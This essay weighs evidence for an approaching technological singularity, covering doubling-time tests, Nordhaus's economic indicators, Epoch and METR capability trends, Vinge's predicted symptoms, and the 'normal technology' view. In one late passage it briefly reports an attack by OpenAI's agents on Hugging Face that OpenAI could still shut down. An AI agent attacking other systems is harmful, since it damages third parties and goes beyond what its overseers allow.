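Growth in world output has not sped up in the 2020s, but that alone doesn't rule out a singularity, because hyperbolic growth stays slow until shortly before output would become infinite. If output followed the simple hyperbola and became infinite in 2060, its annual growth would have risen only from 2.3% in 2016 to 2.9% in 2026. World growth often changes by more than this from one year to the next. Telling the possibilities apart requires a more sensitive test or measurements of quantities that would change earlier.

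### The doubling-time test

One such test is to compare how long a quantity takes to double each time. If the doubling times stay the same, growth is exponential, which is all that lasting acceleration requires. If they shorten, growth is faster than exponential, and if they lengthen, a ceiling may be near. In each row of the table, the first doubling takes ten years.

| Growth | Years for successive doublings | Who expects it |
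|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10, 10, 10, 10 | Believers in lasting acceleration |
| Double exponential | 10, 5.8, 4.2, 3.2 | Kurzweil in 2001 |
| Hyperbolic | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | Believers in a runaway intelligence explosion |
| S-curve that starts at 1/16 of its ceiling | 10, 11.1, 14.4, never | Modis |

The intervals shrink under both hyperbolic and double exponential growth, but only hyperbolic growth leads to a finite date. Under double exponential growth, they shrink by a smaller percentage each time, here by 42%, then 29%, then 22%.

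These signs take a long time to appear. Suppose a quantity now doubles every four months. One forecaster expects that to continue, while another expects each doubling to take 7% less time than the last, which would make the quantity infinite in under five years. After twenty months, the first expects five doublings and the second six. A third forecaster, who expects an S-curve with a distant ceiling, would predict almost the same as the first at that point. Unless the measurements are very good, all three can still claim to be right.

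Progress in AI is especially hard to measure because the tests keep changing. When models approach full marks on a test, researchers write a harder one, and a ten-point gain on the new test may represent more progress than the same gain on the old one. A test with a maximum score also turns any kind of growth into an S-curve, so a leveling-off near the maximum doesn't show whether AI progress is slowing.

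A doubling time also makes sense only for a quantity with a true zero, such as dollars, transistors or hours. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as one at 10°C, and an index with an arbitrary starting point likewise has no meaningful doubling time. We can ask only whether the index gains more points a year than it used to.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

William Nordhaus, who had measured two centuries of progress in computing, looked for signs of a singularity in the American economy in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He asked whether rapid progress in information technology could eventually make the whole economy grow much faster, and considered two ways this might happen.

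On the demand side, the outcome depends on how people spend their money when computing gets cheaper. The economy's growth rate is roughly the average of its sectors' growth rates, weighted by spending on each. If productivity grows by 10% a year in information goods and 1% elsewhere, overall growth is 1.9% when information goods take a tenth of spending and 9.1% when they take nine tenths. But that share grows only if people buy so much more when prices fall that they spend more in total. Farming became far more productive, but its share of the economy shrank because people didn't eat proportionately more.

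On the supply side, what matters is how easily capital can replace labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the cost of labour relative to capital rises by 1%, businesses raise the amount of capital they use per worker by σ%. The ratio of capital's income to labour's income is then proportional to

(effective capital ÷ labour)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where effective capital is the stock of machines multiplied by how productive they are. If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative. Labour then becomes the bottleneck, and its share of income rises as machines improve. If σ is above 1, capital's share rises towards 100%.

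In Nordhaus's illustration, the labour force is constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive every year, and σ is 1.25, which makes the exponent 0.2. If new investment brings the growth of effective capital to 15% a year, capital's income grows about 2.8% a year faster than labour's, and its share rises from a third to 90% in roughly a century. By then output is almost proportional to effective capital. People invest part of that output in more machines, which are also better every year, so the growth rate keeps rising. In *Failed Singularity Model* on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson points out that, oddly, growth in this model accelerates although the rate of innovation never changes.

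The model implies six signs that should appear as a singularity approaches. One, surprisingly, is that wages should grow faster and faster even while workers' share of income falls. This can happen because wages still rise with output per worker, by about 8% for a 10% rise in the illustration.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | More recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing | Faster than in 2005–2019 |
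| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | Rising by about half a point a year | Still rising, at a similar pace |
| Capital goods get much cheaper | Falling slowly, except for computers | Memory chips have become dearer |
| Capital grows relative to output | Falling slowly | AI investment is large but a small part of the total |
| Information technology dominates the capital stock | Rising, but over a century away | Probably rising faster |
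| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing | No clear acceleration |

Four of Nordhaus's six tests gave evidence against a singularity. The other two were positive, but the trends were slow enough to put it about a hundred years off. A seventh test, on demand, was also negative, because Americans have spent a growing share of their money on services such as health care, where productivity grows slowly. Nordhaus tentatively concluded that the singularity is not near.

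The productivity result has changed most since then. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American business grew by somewhat under 3% in 2024 and a little over 2% in 2025, compared with about 1.5% a year between 2005 and 2019. These two years are weak evidence of acceleration, because productivity also grew by around 3% a year in the decade to 2004, when businesses were adopting the internet, and then slowed. Annual figures also vary for reasons unrelated to technology. Productivity rose sharply in 2020, largely because the pandemic closed restaurants and other businesses with low output per hour, and fell in 2022.

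Workers received 53.8% of the output of American non-farm business in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The share averaged about 64% in the second half of the twentieth century. The decline fits Nordhaus's mechanism, but economists also attribute it to the market power of large companies and competition from imports. If the share fell by half a point a year, it would take more than a century to reach zero. Real hourly earnings grew by only about 1% in 2025.

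Investment looks more dramatic. Tom's Hardware reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion the year before. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of American output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. But the buildings, machines and software that Americans own privately are worth well over $60 trillion, so the four companies' planned spending for 2026 is around 1% of that. If the boom lasted, it could quickly raise the information share of capital, but the railway investment boom of the 1840s did not last.

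Half of the six signs now point towards a singularity, though none suggests that one is close. How reassuring this is depends on the kind of singularity. Nordhaus tests for one that arrives through ordinary investment, with innovation at a steady pace. If AI systems began to improve one another rapidly inside a few laboratories, the effects might not appear in the national accounts until companies used the results. Coefficient Giving also argues that economic forecasts give no good reason to dismiss the possibility of transformative AI this century. That seems right, because Nordhaus's tests are better at confirming that an economic acceleration has begun than at ruling out a future one.

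### One acceleration in AI, or a continuing one?

Measurements of AI itself should change before the national accounts do. The Epoch Capabilities Index is meant to keep models comparable as the tests change. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, using models scored on both old and new tests to link the two scales.

Progress on the index sped up once, around April 2024, and has since been fairly steady. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the frontier advanced about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at some 15 points a year. Using data to September 2026, it later estimated a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. The gain from GPT-5 to Astra was equivalent to about 16 points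 a year.

The index has no true zero, but a steady gain can be roughly interpreted using Cunningham and colleagues' conversion. If 6.5 points correspond to algorithms 2.7 times as efficient, 15 points correspond to roughly a tenfold improvement, whether from better algorithms or more computation. A constant gain of 15 points a year is then ordinary exponential growth, with a doubling time of three to four months. A singularity driven by shrinking doubling times would require the yearly gain to keep rising.

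The change in 2024 coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. A new method can speed up progress once without causing further acceleration. Kurzweil's chart of computing is ambiguous in the same way, because a single switch to faster growth around 1940 could explain its upward bend.

METR's time horizons suit the doubling-time test better, because hours have a true zero. METR records how long skilled people take to complete each task in a set, mostly software tasks, and how often a given model succeeds at them. It then fits a curve of success rate against task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In the January 2026 edition, *Time Horizon 1.1*, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached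 about 12 hours.

In that edition, the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024, which looks like the shrinking pattern. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, but over two years a correction of that size would lengthen the doubling time only from 89 days to about 93. Later estimates, however, do not continue the shrinkage. Anthropic puts the doubling time at roughly four months, and the UK AI Security Institute puts it at 4.2 months for a stricter horizon, at which models succeed 80% of the time. The horizons are therefore consistent with one acceleration around 2024, as is the index.

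METR's time-horizon measurements may not settle the matter soon. Claude Mythos Preview scored "at least 16 hours" in the spring of 2026, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, because too few of them are that long. The chart could look much the same whether the horizon kept doubling every four months from March, reaching about 76 hours by December, or stalled at 20 hours. METR would need many more tasks that take an expert weeks, and would have to pay experts to complete them to find out how long they take. Even below the 16-hour limit, the error range for a single recent model usually spans more than a factor of two, while the first two forecasters' predictions differ by only a factor of two after twenty months.

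Businesses have adopted AI much more slowly than it has improved. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI, as measured by the Census Bureau, rose from 18% to 22% between November 2025 and July 2026. At that rate, the share takes more than two years to double, and it can double only twice before it approaches 100%. The ratio of firms that use AI to firms that don't rose from 0.22 to 0.28 over the same period. If that ratio keeps growing at the same rate, as it would if adoption followed an S-curve, half of all firms will use AI by late 2029.

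Companies can also use AI without profiting from it. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were extending the use of AI agents across the business, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%, even though models improved rapidly during that year. This figure could miss some progress, because a company whose gain grew from 1% of earnings to 5% counts the same in both years.

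### The symptoms Vinge expected

In 1993 Vinge listed developments that people should notice as the singularity approached. He had already seen the first among science-fiction writers, who had once been able to set galactic empires millions of years in the future but now found that their most careful extrapolations reached something unknowable within decades. He expected other creative people to face a similar problem, and had heard comic-book writers worry about how to impress readers once technology could produce any visible effect.

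This has largely happened. Anyone can now generate a convincing picture or video of almost anything from a written description, so spectacle impresses people less than it used to. This change is a poor sign of superhuman intelligence, though, because it requires only good image software.

Vinge also predicted that automation would take over ever higher-level jobs, that a smaller and more elite part of humanity would do the truly productive work, and that real technological unemployment would finally arrive. Higher-level tasks are clearly being automated. In 1993 he could point to programs that did algebra or helped draw designs, while AI now writes most of the code at one company that develops it.

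Mass unemployment has not followed. The American unemployment rate stayed between 4% and 5% in 2025. The clearest warning comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), who found no widespread displacement but did find that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Higher interest rates and a fall in hiring after the pandemic boom may explain part of the gap. Even mass unemployment would not by itself show that a singularity was coming, because AI could replace most office workers and then stop improving.

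Another symptom was that ideas would spread faster and even radical ones would soon seem commonplace. Vinge recalled that when he began writing, an idea took decades to reach the wider culture, and by 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months. He added that he might be losing his imagination with age. Recent examples point both ways. ChatGPT reached an estimated hundred million users about two months after its launch. But the heads of leading AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development only in September 2026, three and a half years after a widely publicized open letter had asked for a six-month pause. Testing for this symptom would require a fair sample of ideas, because otherwise people will mostly remember the ones that spread fast.

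Vinge also thought that people would pay more and more attention to the singularity until the idea became commonplace. This has happened, at least among people who work in AI. But such talk is weak evidence that a singularity is near, since people talk about many things that never happen, and companies can attract investment by saying that their technology is about to transform the world.

The symptoms are only moderately useful, because most of those that have appeared would also appear if technology kept improving exponentially without ever producing a break. The symptom that would best distinguish Vinge's view is the event itself, which he expected to surprise even the researchers who caused it.

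### A singularity that feels ordinary

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks people may not find the singularity very startling. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that it was so far much less weird than it seemed it should be.

He attributes this to how quickly people adjust. They are amazed when AI writes a beautiful paragraph, and soon they want to know when it will write a beautiful novel. "Wonders become routine", he writes, and then people expect them as a minimum. He asks readers to compare how the AI of 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with how the five years actually felt. He expects the 2030s to be wildly different in some respects, with whole classes of jobs disappearing, while people go on loving their families and swimming in lakes.

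Altman also describes feedback loops that could speed up progress. Scientists use AI to do AI research, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and profits pay for more data centres. He suggests that robots could eventually run the whole supply chain that builds more robots. He writes that if AI allowed a decade of research in a year or a month, progress would obviously be quite different.

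On this account, progress is a single smooth exponential curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Like the supposed knee, this is true of every exponential at every date. It explains why a singularity might feel ordinary to people living through it, but it is no evidence that they are in one. A smooth exponential also fits badly with the feedback loops, because loops strong enough to compress a decade of progress into a month would make growth faster than exponential.

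The event horizon, which Altman uses as an image in the essay's first sentence, suits his argument better. According to general relativity, an astronaut falling into a very large black hole would feel nothing special on crossing its horizon but could not return, so a change can be irreversible without being noticeable. The astronaut would later notice the tidal forces, which grow without limit near the singularity, so the comparison supports a gentle beginning but not a gentle end. The blogger thezvi makes a related complaint in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, that Altman tries to reassure readers when things will not be fine by default.

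In July 2026 Altman went further, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Elon Musk said much the same about recent advances, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed. He argued that a singularity would require AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, whereas these agents were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

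A rebuttal from the University of Sydney also concerns whether AI acts independently. AI helps to generate training data and improve the software around a model, but people start each round of training, and the model doesn't rewrite itself as it runs. This is a good reason to doubt that AI has become autonomous. It is less relevant to whether progress is accelerating, since a process that includes people can still speed up if AI does enough of the work.

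### The case for normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect gradual change but draw the opposite conclusion from it. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and write that calling AI normal "is not to understate its impact" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They object to both utopian and dystopian accounts for treating AI almost as a separate species.

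Their argument depends on separating progress in AI from its effects. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the essay, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as large language models. Companies turn it into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Early users then adopt the products, for example to make simple apps for themselves. Finally, society adapts, perhaps to everyone having highly personalized software. Each stage has its own delays, and a model's high test score doesn't show that a product built on the model is useful.

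Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades. The figures on adoption and earnings fit this well. Their theory also explains why measurements of models and of the economy can disagree without either being wrong. It predicts the pattern in the 2026 record, in which capabilities double in months and adoption doubles in years.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* examines the assumptions behind this slow timeline and what would follow if nobody could develop human-level AI in the lab alone. If AI has to learn a job by doing it, slow adoption will also slow AI's improvement. If labs can create most of the necessary experience through simulated tasks, AI could become far more capable before most businesses have changed how they work. The time horizons have grown quickly enough to make the second possibility plausible for software, where a computer can often check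 the result, but there is much less evidence for it in work such as nursing or management.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual effects don't show AI to be an ordinary technology, because they may be gradual only at first. The objection is strong, since every curve in the doubling-time table starts with the same ten years. The adoption figures so far show that AI's early effects resemble those of electricity. But people had to adapt businesses to electricity, and the figures can't show what would happen if AI could do that work for its own adoption.

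Both sides can also accommodate much of the evidence without changing their views. In a guide on their website AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their essay surged after the disappointing release of GPT-5, since one product should not change anyone's view of AI's long-run path. They are right, and a single impressive release should not count against their position either. They describe that position as a worldview and acknowledge that contradictory worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them.

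A test of the two views should therefore use several years of economic data. American productivity has not grown much faster than 3% a year for any sustained period since the Second World War. If output per hour grew by 5% a year for five years, and the economy was not recovering from a slump, AI's effect on productivity would no longer look like that of electricity or the internet. If productivity growth were still around 2% in the mid-2030s, after most businesses had adopted AI, Altman's description of the takeoff would look badly wrong.

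### Would it count if nobody noticed?

On the view that Yudkowsky called Accelerating Change, a singularity that nobody notices is hard to tell from fast exponential growth. Kurzweil defines the singularity as a rupture in human history, which people would surely notice eventually, but perhaps not at the time. The inventions that Gordon describes reached Americans one by one, and the size of the change is clearest when one compares 1870 with 1940. If the 2060s differ from the 2020s by much more than that, historians could reasonably speak of a singularity that felt ordinary from day to day. But they would have to choose how much change was enough, because the curve would have no distinct point where the singularity began unless doubling times shrank.

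The Event Horizon depends on whether people can predict the future, not on how they feel. Daily life could remain pleasant and familiar while superhuman minds made the important decisions for reasons nobody understood. This would still be a singularity in this sense, though people who didn't try to forecast anything might miss it. Altman probably doesn't think this has happened, because in the essay where he announces that we have crossed the event horizon, he also predicts robots in 2027 and what people will do with their time in the 2030s.

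An Intelligence Explosion consists of AI systems producing better AI systems at an increasing rate, so it could happen without anyone outside the laboratories knowing. Slow adoption might hide it from the public for months or years. Outsiders could still detect it from the doubling times of AI capability, provided the tests had no ceiling and the companies published the results. So far the doubling times have shortened once, around 2024, and the best-known measure of them reached its limit in the spring of 2026.
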